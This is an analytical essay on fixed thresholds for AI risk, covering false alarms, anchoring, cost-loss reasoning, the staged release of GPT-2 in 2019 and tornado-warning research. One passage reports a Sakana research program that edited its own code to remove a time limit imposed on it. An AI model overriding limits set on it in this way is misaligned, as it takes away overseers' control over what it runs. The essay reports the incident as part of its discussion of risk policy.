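# The costs of fixed thresholds for AI risk: false alarms, anchoring and complacency after uneventful crossings

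## Fixed thresholds, false alarms and what it means when nothing happens

A fixed threshold is a limit set in advance, such as a level of AI capability or an amount of computing power, that is meant to trigger a warning or an action when crossed. Older industries have long used such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, a limit that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). AI developers adopted the idea more recently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dates it to 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists twelve developers that have since published frontier safety policies.

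Most of these policies rest on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stricter safeguards are required. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could advise someone without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person in the example has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. The developer of such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must hold the model back. Karnofsky calls this kind of promise an if-then commitment.

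The threshold is based on a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what capabilities. Here the threat model is that many would-be attackers lack only expert advice, and that a chatbot could provide it. If this is wrong, the threshold is probably in the wrong place.

A compute threshold uses a cruder measure. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and gives its provider extra duties, once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). This measure is attractive because anyone planning a training run can calculate the number of operations before the model exists. But Koessler and colleagues call training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, suitable only for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They think capability is a better proxy but still imperfect, because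 harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared.

### Why draw the line beforehand

A fixed threshold is usually part of a precommitment, a decision that binds later action so that pressure or habit cannot change it. Pressure is the more familiar worry, because companies with a finished model have strong incentives to decide that its risk is acceptable after all. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance guards against this, but also gives companies a new reason to produce low estimates of risk.

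The argument from habit is stronger because it doesn't assume bad faith. AI improves in steps, and people tend to judge each step against the one before. Suppose a company will release any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster, compared with the models already on the market. Ten releases can each pass that test while the yearly chance rises by ten points in total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem, in which each model looks safe compared with existing ones but the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Measuring every model against a world without modern AI, for instance one with only 2023-level technology, would reveal the total increase.

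Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of thirteen published safety frameworks refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. They call the likely result a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each decision looks justified on its own and nobody notices the cumulative risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same concern about comparisons with earlier AI, warning of a "gradual normalization of intolerable risks". A fixed threshold gives people something to measure that drift against.

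Climate research offers some experimental support for this. *Informing the Boiling Frog* describes a study in which people saw either a fictional town's winter temperatures or a record of whether its lake froze each year, with the same underlying trend in both. The full results, in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), cover 799 participants. Those who saw the yes-or-no data rated the impact of climate change higher, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Follow-up work suggested that this was because yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. The effect can help a slow change get attention, but it also hints at a drawback. A threshold can make a smooth trend look like a jump, and people who then expect a jump in harm may feel misled when none comes.

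AI has already had uneventful crossings of this kind. A 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, recalls that in 2010 an AI editing its own code to escape a restriction would have counted as an obvious sign of danger. Then a research program from the Japanese startup Sakana did roughly that, removing a time limit on its own work. The explanation was mundane, since the program fixed error messages and running out of time produced one. Hardly anyone was alarmed. The essay's author guesses that nothing will seem scary once a real AI has done it, but cannot say the relaxed reaction was wrong.

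*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers act on the thresholds they would have set in 2020, such as pausing when a model shows what looks like deception, because a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop. If people worry less after a threshold is crossed without harm, they may have grown used to something they were right to fear, or they may have learned that the threshold marked the wrong thing. The uneventful crossing alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

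### Three charges

Critics of fixed thresholds make three main charges. One is that crossing a threshold without visible harm makes people complacent and discredits the next warning. The usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 and then released. In weather forecasting this is called the cry-wolf effect, and researchers have tried to measure it with tornado warnings.

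Another criticism is anchoring, where an early number or description keeps influencing later judgements even after better information arrives. A threshold reflects somebody's threat model at the time of writing, and tests, staff and laws then come to depend on it. The last criticism is crowding out, where effort goes to the listed risks and other risks get less attention.

Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments and is married to Anthropic's president, concedes much of this. He writes that today's commitments may come to look ill-conceived or irrelevant, that risks nobody has thought of may matter more, and that the method is poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents. But he argues that perfect foresight is unnecessary because many threats call for the same protections. Strong security around a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system)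 helps against most of them. This is a better response to the anchoring objection than to the crowding-out objection, because harm from customers' ordinary use has little to do with stolen weights.

These objections to fixed thresholds do not justify waiting for harm before responding. *Proactive If-Then Safety Cases* argues that for some dangers, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, there is a substantial probability that the first incident would be an unacceptably large catastrophe. Alarms for such dangers have to come early to be useful, and early alarms will often be false.

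### How many false alarms are too many

Weather forecasters express this exactly by assigning a cost to each of the four outcomes a warning system can produce. C is the cost of protection, and L is the loss without it.

| | Harm occurs | No harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit: costs C | False alarm: costs C |
| **No warning** | Miss: costs L | Correct silence: costs nothing |

The false alarm ratio is the share of all warnings that turn out false:

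false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, reports that the false alarm ratio for US tornado warnings, the share of warnings with no tornado, was 74 percent over a five-year period. The false alarm rate is instead the share of harmless occasions on which the system issued a warning. The two terms are easy to confuse, and a *Corrigendum* (2009) corrects a case in which meteorologists had printed one where they meant the other.

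The share of harmless days that get a warning can be far lower than the share of warnings that are false. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty and costs a tenth of the loss to guard against. With his example forecasting system, the average cost is lowest when about 8 percent of harmless days get a warning. Because harmless days are so common, about five in six of all warnings are false by his figures.

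Is that too many? The cost-loss rule gives the standard answer. Let p be the probability of harm. Staying silent costs p × L on average, while protection costs C whatever happens. Protection is therefore worth it when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C / L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the cost-loss ratio (C/L) to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering a shout costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. C/L is therefore one tenth, so the boy should shout whenever he puts the chance of a wolf above 10 percent. Suppose he always shouts at exactly 10 percent, and he is well calibrated, so a wolf comes on one in ten of those occasions. Nine in ten shouts will be false, but the village will be no worse off for having listened. A high false alarm ratio alone therefore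 does not show that an alarm is bad.

If a boy shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10 percent, and his estimates are well calibrated, at most nine in ten of his shouts will be false alarms. Some of his shouts will come when he is nearly certain, and those will mostly be right. If his estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, 45 percent of his shouts will be false alarms.

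The simple rule leaves out the fact that the villagers in the fable stopped listening. Roulston and Smith add this by assuming that a smaller share of people respond as the warning threshold falls and false alarms become more common. The best threshold then moves above C/L, sometimes far above. In one version, where protection is very cheap, it rises to about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that the UK's weather service used for early warnings of severe weather. Their response curves are assumptions, and they say the real relationship is poorly understood. Still, the curves show that anyone who objects that false alarms damage credibility has to establish both that people stop responding and that the lost responses lead to greater losses than the early warnings prevent.

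Fear of ruin, by contrast, favors more warnings. When Stephenson looks for the setting that best limits losses in a very bad month, instead of the average loss, the share of harmless days with a warning rises from 8 percent to 23 percent, and about nine in ten warnings are then false. Both adjustments seem relevant to AI, where the feared losses are catastrophic and the audience may be impatient, but there is no general formula for deciding which should take priority.

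These tools are also hard to apply to AI thresholds. A tornado warning applies to a specific place and period, so anyone can score it within hours, and forecasters have many to score. AI thresholds rarely come with a date by which harm should have appeared, and developers have crossed only a handful. A ratio computed from three or four crossings would mean very little, so each crossing needs its own explanation.

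### Four reasons why nothing may follow

When people say that nothing happened after a threshold was crossed, they usually mean that nobody observed any harm, but harm may still have occurred. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of global cybercrime damage of $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. AI could add several billion dollars of damage a year without a noticeable change in the total.

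Where harm really is absent, there are four possible reasons, which call for different responses. Anterola and colleagues use a formula that helps to separate them. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success, then scale the result by how freely people can access the model.

**There was no danger.** The model did not raise any of those quantities enough to matter, and the line was too low or marked the wrong ability. A controlled trial with the safeguards switched off would support this explanation if people with the model did no better at the dangerous task, or at a harmless stand-in for it, than people with ordinary search tools. The testers have to try hard, though, because, as Karnofsky points out, a model that fails a test may pass it with better prompting, further training or more tools.

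A model may cross a threshold without causing harm because of luck. It had the dangerous ability and its safeguards were weak, but nobody capable tried to cause harm, or an attempt failed by chance. Signs of this are near misses (events that could have ended in harm but did not), safeguards that expert testers break easily, and a success rate well above zero in realistic trials when few real attempts are known. A quiet period is weak evidence against luck. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model is harmless and that it carries a 5 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. One quiet year should lower their belief in the danger only from 50 percent to about 49, and ten quiet years to about 37. People tend to lower their estimates much faster than this, as NASA did when space shuttles with known faults kept landing safely.

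**The precautions worked.** Developers would most like to give this explanation, but successful precautions remove much of the evidence for it. The remaining evidence includes records of serious attempts that the safeguards blocked, trials in which the same model is dangerous without its safeguards and harmless with them, and harm in places where an equally capable model circulates without safeguards. The last comparison is the most persuasive, but it is hard to make, and Anterola and colleagues had to assume their own values for how much each form of release changes the risk. The effective precaution may also be one that the developer didn't take. For example, tight controls on DNA synthesis could stop someone from making a weapon even if a chatbot had explained perfectly how to do it.

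Harm may still follow an uneventful crossing, because attackers need time to learn, prices fall, and small injuries add up. If the harm is only delayed, the quantities in the formula should already be changing: more attempts, higher success rates in tests such as the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues use to measure skill, or a growing count of minor incidents. But without a deadline, this explanation can be used to defend any alarm indefinitely. Whoever sets a threshold should also state how long the harm would take to appear and what would count as early signs.

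More than one of these can be true of the same crossing, and the evidence needed to tell them apart is often missing. When Anterola and colleagues tried to quantify biological risk, they found too little evidence to support any quantitative threshold.

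## GPT-2, 2019: a language model held back and then released

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. By November it had released it, and no serious harm followed. Sceptics were still citing the episode in 2026, when Anthropic warned about a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

GPT-2 learned to write by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued them as a news report and invented a biologist from La Paz who had found the animals. It also sometimes made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI estimated in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that about half of the model's attempts on familiar topics were reasonable.

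### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and released them from smallest to largest. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so this schedule was not the original plan. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, explaining that the gaps would give people time to study each model before the next one. MIT Technology Review called this a revision of the company's stance. In August OpenAI added that a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could still change its plan to release the largest one, but it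 did not say how much misuse would be enough.

### The warning and the headlines

In its announcement, OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media content, and automating spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

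GPT-2 became known as the model that was "too dangerous to release", although none of OpenAI's posts about the release that year contains the phrase. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, attributes it to a flurry of media coverage. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* complained that the reporting was often in-depth but the headlines weren't, so the public probably still believed the text generator was too dangerous to publish.

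If GPT-2 had been too dangerous to release, its release should have caused harm, so the uneventful full release in November 2019 appears to refute that claim. It doesn't refute OpenAI's weaker written claim that the model might be the beginning of concerns it expected to grow. OpenAI is partly to blame for the confusion, though. It gave journalists access to the full model before other researchers had it, and its staff may have put things more strongly in conversation than in print.

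*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community and reports several motives inside OpenAI for holding back GPT-2. Some staff feared misuse, and people told one senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, not to release such a model before the 2018 US midterm elections. But Cameron also described the decision as symbolic. He thought labs would badly need new publication habits within five years and had to start practising while it would still "seem like a big joke". A Google team had just mentioned long, realistic articles as an exciting application of similar technology, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject first.

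So the warning was partly a drill. A drill isn't a false alarm as long as people know it's a drill, but OpenAI was also telling them that the danger might be real.

### What OpenAI learned before the full release

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether people believe GPT-2's news stories. In their early work, a person picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. In one group, 72 percent of readers judged the stories credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

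Their follow-up took out the human editor. Solaiman and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's final report on the episode, include the details. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, always starting from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then stripped out advertisements and other debris. Two hundred people per model each read one story and scored it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added up the three scores and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10. The averages were:

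- 355 million parameters: 6.07
- 774 million parameters: 6.72
- 1.5 billion parameters: 6.91

The gap between the two largest models was too small to rule out chance. Many readers couldn't follow the logic of the stories, and one complained about a reference to two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. But others excused the errors because the story seemed plausible, and nobody said in their written comments that they suspected a machine.

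OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small gap in survey scores between the largest model and the one released before it as a reason for publishing the largest model. Comparing each model with the previous one can let risk build up unnoticed over a series of releases. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one, more than four times the gap that OpenAI cited. The survey also had no human-written story for comparison, so it could show that the last increase was small but not that the largest model was safe.

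Detectors for GPT-2's text fell short of the accuracy OpenAI thought a working system would probably need, which was 99.9 percent or more. A simple detector that looked at words and word pairs was right 88 percent of the time on the smallest model's text and 74 percent on the largest model's, where guessing would score 50. A detector that was itself a trained language model reached about 95 percent on the largest model's text. If one article in a hundred is machine-written, a detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both machine-written and human-written articles will mostly raise false alarms. Out of 10,000 articles, it correctly flags 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flags 495 human-written ones, so 84 percent of its alarms are false.

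To study deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The text it then produced mostly kept to each ideology. An existing detector did much worse on this text than on ordinary GPT-2 output. The experiment showed that someone could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

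Outside the laboratory, OpenAI found people discussing the use of GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that low-skilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They could not draw the same conclusion about governments or sophisticated criminals, whose work is harder to observe.

### Copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two graduate students at Brown University published a model of the same size that month, and the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one in September. Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded a comparable model four to seven months earlier if OpenAI had not withheld GPT-2.

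Some developers delayed or limited their own releases. The AI company Hugging Face held back its larger version until OpenAI released its own, and so did AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that thought the fake news risk was exaggerated. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large and published the code but not the model. Cameron attributed Nvidia's choice to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, which seems fair given that it relied entirely on other people's cooperation.

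### The arguments at the time

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that withholding GPT-2 differed from responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publishes. EFF pointed out that with GPT-2 there was no maker to notify and no flaw to patch, and that OpenAI had set no date for publication. It also objected that OpenAI had listed dangers in bullet points without a rigorous risk assessment, while preventing outsiders from making their own.

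The change to a staged release in May partly answered this criticism, because a staged release ends in publication. The complaint about evidence was harder to answer, because OpenAI had announced the danger before arranging most of the research on it.

Other critics thought withholding the model was pointless. An assistant professor at New York University told reporters that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. This was roughly right about the difficulty, but the Brown students' model took six months to appear. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, although its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had chosen wrongly.

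Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Shevlane explains that this suspicion is hard for a lab to avoid because a powerful new ability is grounds for both worry and scientific credit, so a lab that says its model is dangerous is also saying that it is impressive. One researcher mocked the announcement by noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 and adding, "So it's dangerous now." Another made the cry-wolf argument in 2020, writing about AI researchers in general that people would stop taking them seriously if they warned of human-level AI after every breakthrough.

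Defenders of the delay mostly argued about the future. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), also in The Gradient, argued that the only sustainable path for AI research was to weigh the possible misuse of models before releasing them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

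The best illustration of how these arguments worked in practice is Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany. In June 2019 Leahy announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, called him and explained how states might use such a model for disinformation. Leahy took the point but still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. What mattered, the researcher said, was that labs should feel free to take their time with models that worried them, and this was an early chance to make that normal. Leahy changed his mind at once. (His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original anyway.)

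The argument that persuaded him didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. This supports OpenAI's decision, but it makes the warning less credible, because an organisation that raises alarms to establish a habit will sometimes raise them over harmless things.

### Clark's second look

Five years later Clark, by then at Anthropic, revisited the decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with significantly better systems that came out far later, and that the effects had so far been smaller than he expected. The most disruptive use of language models was probably one that OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-grade content to make money online, which people can do without malicious intent.

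Clark traces some of this to a mistake about who the attackers would be. He and his colleagues had asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, but very few organisations have OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for everyone else to use. OpenAI had partly foreseen this by the end of 2019. Solaiman and colleagues warned that a simple interface could let unskilled people produce fake text, and that nobody could predict when this would happen.

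He also regrets that the team claimed more than it had tested. It could cite a study of fake news articles, but it had no experiment to support its claim about impersonation.

He also suspects that withholding the model backfired because people built copies to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published it. Shevlane's interviews give this some support. Leahy said the mystique around GPT-2 had attracted him, and the Brown students built their model after failing to get access to the original. But Google also encouraged copies by giving Leahy and the Brown students free computing, apparently because projects like theirs showed off its chips. Even if Clark is right, publishing the model would not have reduced attackers' access, because they could have downloaded the original on the first day.

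Clark's last point is that GPT-2 became much cheaper to train. He starts from a public estimate that training it cost $50,000 in 2019 and doubles that to be conservative. He calculates $250 for 2024 and doubles that too, so the cost falls from $100,000 to $500, a factor of 200 in five years. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, puts the later cost at only about $20. Estimates of the original cost vary a good deal, and Salesforce's researchers put it at $250,000, which would make the fall steeper.

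Clark concludes from this that nobody can control a technology that gets so cheap so fast. This is a strong argument against withholding GPT-2 permanently, but a much weaker one against delaying its release by several months, which is all OpenAI attempted.

### A wrong warning or an early one

Four things could explain why nothing happened: GPT-2 was never dangerous, the world was lucky, the precautions worked, or the harm was only delayed. GPT-2 is easier to judge than most cases because OpenAI eventually dropped its precaution and, in November 2019, let anyone download the full model. If withholding the model had prevented harm, harm should have followed its release, but Clark's account implies that little did. The delay might have helped indirectly by giving people time to prepare, but the main technical defence it produced was a detector that OpenAI itself considered inadequate.

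Luck is also a poor explanation. It can explain the absence of a single catastrophe that nobody happened to attempt, but the harms on OpenAI's list were small and numerous, such as fake articles and phishing emails, so the same luck would have been needed thousands of times. There is no good way to rule out secret use by a government.

The remaining explanations for the lack of known misuse are that GPT-2 was harmless or that the harm was delayed, and both seem partly true. GPT-2 was probably too weak and too awkward to use to be worth an attacker's trouble. This is an inference from the lack of known cases. Nobody ran the experiment that would settle the question by comparing how much convincing spam or propaganda people could produce with and without the model. Solaiman and colleagues listed the time and expertise that a model saves among the things researchers still needed to measure.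 The harms OpenAI described did occur later, with GPT-2's successors.

It therefore helps to distinguish wrong warnings from early ones. A warning is wrong if the harm could not come about in the way described, and early if it does come about that way but later than people were led to expect. Nobody can tell which kind a warning is when it is issued, and for years afterwards both kinds look like false alarms. After a wrong warning people should drop the threat model, but after an early one they should keep it and move the threshold. If they treat an early warning as wrong, they stop heeding it just as the harm begins to appear.

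Calling a failed warning "early" can be an excuse, but we can check by comparing the steps in the original threat model with what later happened. OpenAI's threat model was fairly accurate about the kinds of misuse, but inaccurate about who would be responsible and when, although the announcement gave no date and said only that concerns might grow. Judging by Clark's evidence, the warning was mostly early, with some errors that more time would not have fixed.

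Precautions taken too early can also disrupt useful work without preventing harm. OpenAI's delay kept most researchers from studying the larger models for months and made the public somewhat less patient with such warnings. It probably prevented little misuse, since hardly anyone seems to have wanted to misuse the model.

### How far the case supports the charge

In the short run, GPT-2 seems to have made AI companies more cautious rather than complacent. Shevlane found that Google, Microsoft and Facebook all held back models or parts of them over the following year or so, citing risk. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an online service where it could monitor users and cut them off, which one employee described as "unfinished business from GPT-2". *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended staged release.

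The charge is more plausible over a longer period. In 2025 OpenAI published an account of its approach to safety, and Miles Brundage, its former policy lead, said it rewrote the history of GPT-2. He objected that it treated the earlier caution as a product of outdated assumptions (Fortune, 2025). He feared that it set up a burden of proof under which companies keep releasing models unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He accepted that, in hindsight, immediate release would probably have been fine, but he did not think this made the caution unreasonable given what people knew in 2019. If he read the document correctly, OpenAI was using the lack of serious harm from GPT-2 to argue against warnings like its own.

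Clark's change of mind is a milder example. By 2024 he increasingly disagreed with proposals for AI licences and for limits on openly available models, partly because of what he had learned from GPT-2. This need not be complacency, because he had found that he was bad at forecasting dates and severity and had lowered his confidence, as a good forecaster should. He still wanted governments to monitor AI's abilities and effects, which OpenAI had recommended in the original announcement.

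Nobody has measured whether GPT-2 made the public or officials trust later warnings less. People who cite GPT-2 when arguing against a new warning might have dismissed that warning anyway and chosen GPT-2 only as a familiar example.

A bigger problem with using GPT-2 as evidence against fixed thresholds is that OpenAI had never said what a model would have to do to be held back. According to Cameron, staff played with GPT-2, were startled by how good it had become, and grew worried. The case is an example of what can happen when experts raise an alarm based on an impression and get the timing wrong, so it can't show that thresholds set in advance fail.

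If OpenAI had promised in 2018 to hold back any model whose news stories readers found as credible as a real newspaper's, it would have had to run the credibility study before announcing GPT-2. That would have dealt with much of EFF's complaint and some of Clark's. But the result would have depended on the details of the study. In the comparison that OpenAI published in August 2019, GPT-2 would have stayed below the threshold, because its stories scored 72 percent for credibility and the New York Times scored 83 percent. Solaiman and colleagues also report a comparison in which GPT-2 would have reached it, with readers rating hand-picked stories from the two largest models about the same as real articles, at around 75 percent.

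## Tornado warnings: what repeated false alarms do to public response

The US National Weather Service issues thousands of tornado warnings a year, and about three in four are false alarms. It records every warning and tornado, so researchers can check whether people respond less where warnings have often been false. They have looked for this cry-wolf effect in casualty records, interviews, online surveys and laboratory games. Several studies found an effect, usually modest, but the largest survey found none.

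A tornado warning means that people in a particular area should take shelter at once. If no tornado comes, nobody announces that the warning was false, so residents form their own impression of its accuracy.

### Deaths and injuries

If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill and injure more people where false alarms are more common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a regression to control for other factors. They found that when the local false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, depending on the area and period used to calculate the ratio.

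In a later book chapter, *The Socioeconomic Impact of Tornadoes* (Sutter and Simmons, 2010), the same two economists explain their method in more detail and report a smaller effect. For each tornado, they calculated the share of the state's warnings over the previous twelve months that had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, about 12 percentage points, was associated with 10 percent more deaths and 9 percent more injuries.

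These estimates depend heavily on a few storms. Of almost 21,000 tornadoes in the data, only 347 killed anyone, and 41 of those caused half of all the deaths. In the same regression, warnings issued 16 to 20 minutes ahead were associated with 57 percent more deaths than no warning, which is hard to believe. Sutter and Simmons think this may be an anomaly caused by a handful of very deadly tornadoes that forecasters had anticipated. In 1987, a tornado killed 30 people in Saragosa, Texas, despite 22 minutes' notice. The immigrant community there watched Spanish-language channels, which did not broadcast the warning. Casualty records don't show whether victims ignored a warning or never heard it.

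Even if the estimates are right, they don't show that the Weather Service should warn less often. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size, so the service could not reduce casualties by accepting shorter warning times to get fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Better equipment helped with both. According to Sutter and Simmons, Doppler radar raised the share of tornadoes with a warning from 35 to 60 percent and lowered the false alarm ratio from 79 to 76 percent. Expected deaths fell by 45 percent, and they attribute perhaps a tenth to a fifth of that decline to the lower false alarm ratio.

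False alarms are also expensive when everyone obeys them. Sutter and Simmons value the time that Americans spent under tornado warnings at about $3 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of the total cost of tornadoes. This is an upper estimate because it counts everyone in a warned county, including people who carried on as normal. In 2007 the Weather Service began warning smaller areas around each storm instead of whole counties. In tests this cut the warned area by 70 to 75 percent without leaving out anyone at risk.

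### What people did when warned

Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly. They telephoned 804 people within about a month of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had done. They then compared the answers with each county's false alarm ratio over three years.

People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to act. By the study's estimates, a ten-percentage-point increase in the false alarm rate lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18 percent. The odds of taking shelter, compared with doing nothing, fell by almost 40 percent.

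But these people didn't seem to know that they lived with more false alarms. On a scale from 1 to 10, 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms 1 or 2, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most of the areas. The county's ratio did not predict their ratings once other factors were held constant, and their ratings did not predict whether they took action. So if there was a cry-wolf effect, it did not depend on people keeping count of false alarms. They may have remembered a few wasted trips to the basement, or picked up relaxed habits from their neighbours.

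The counties may also have differed in some other way. The 804 people lived in only 17 places, so there were only about 17 false alarm ratios to compare. The storms ranged from no tornado to tornadoes in the second-strongest category, and Trainor and colleagues did not control for storm strength. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to reach took part, and respondents were more often female and elderly than their neighbours. Trainor and colleagues call the result the first direct evidence of its kind but urge "significant caution" in interpreting it.

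The most obvious way false alarms could change behaviour is by making people distrust the forecasters. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought the warning system made more mistakes trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future tornado. The mistakes included tornadoes that came without a warning, so a forecaster who issues fewer warnings may also lose trust. The future tornado was hypothetical, which weakens the finding. The distrust may also have come first, if people who already disliked the forecasters remembered more of their errors.

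Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, reached the opposite conclusion using a much larger sample. They ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 people in twelve southeastern states, where tornadoes kill the most Americans, and kept about 4,050 responses after removing unreliable ones. They matched each person to their county's warning record over the previous five years. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it had received predicted whether people said they had acted on a warning.

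People again underestimated how often warnings were false, guessing 39 percent on average when the true average was about 87 percent. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have taken action, the reverse of a cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but people who take shelter when no tornado comes may simply be more likely to notice false alarms.

Many respondents did not seem to resent false alarms. When a warning proved false, they felt relieved and grateful, and were no angrier than they had been during the warning. Fifty-eight percent agreed that a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions, while 38 percent agreed that it would make them more likely to second-guess the next one. However, these answers were about a hypothetical event, and people may have said what seemed responsible.

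### Why the surveys disagree

One explanation is that the false alarm ratios in the southeastern survey were nearly all high, which makes it hard to detect what effect a lower ratio would have. About 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where no tornado warning had come true in five years.

A narrow spread of false alarm ratios makes an effect harder to find. Trainor and colleagues' figures imply, with 95 percent confidence, that a rise of ten percentage points in the false alarm ratio lowers the odds of acting by between 6 and 29 percent. The same calculation for Lim and colleagues, using the wider limits of their two analyses, gives anything from 6 percent lower to 15 percent higher. These ranges barely touch, so chance and the narrow spread are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies.

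False alarms may do most of their harm to public response by the time half or two-thirds of warnings are false, so that going from 80 to 90 percent changes little. The surveys also differed, because Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific event in the past few weeks, usually a serious one, while Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of tornado warnings in general. People also mean different things by "false alarm". In the telephone interviews, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, 35 percent described a warning with no good reason behind it, and 7 percent thought of a test or a broken siren.

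All these studies compare people who differ in many ways besides their experience of false alarms. Experiments can avoid this problem because researchers decide who gets the false alarms.

### Salting the roads

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which students played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 simulated winter nights, they chose whether to salt the roads, which cost $1,000. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. By the cost-loss rule, salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent.

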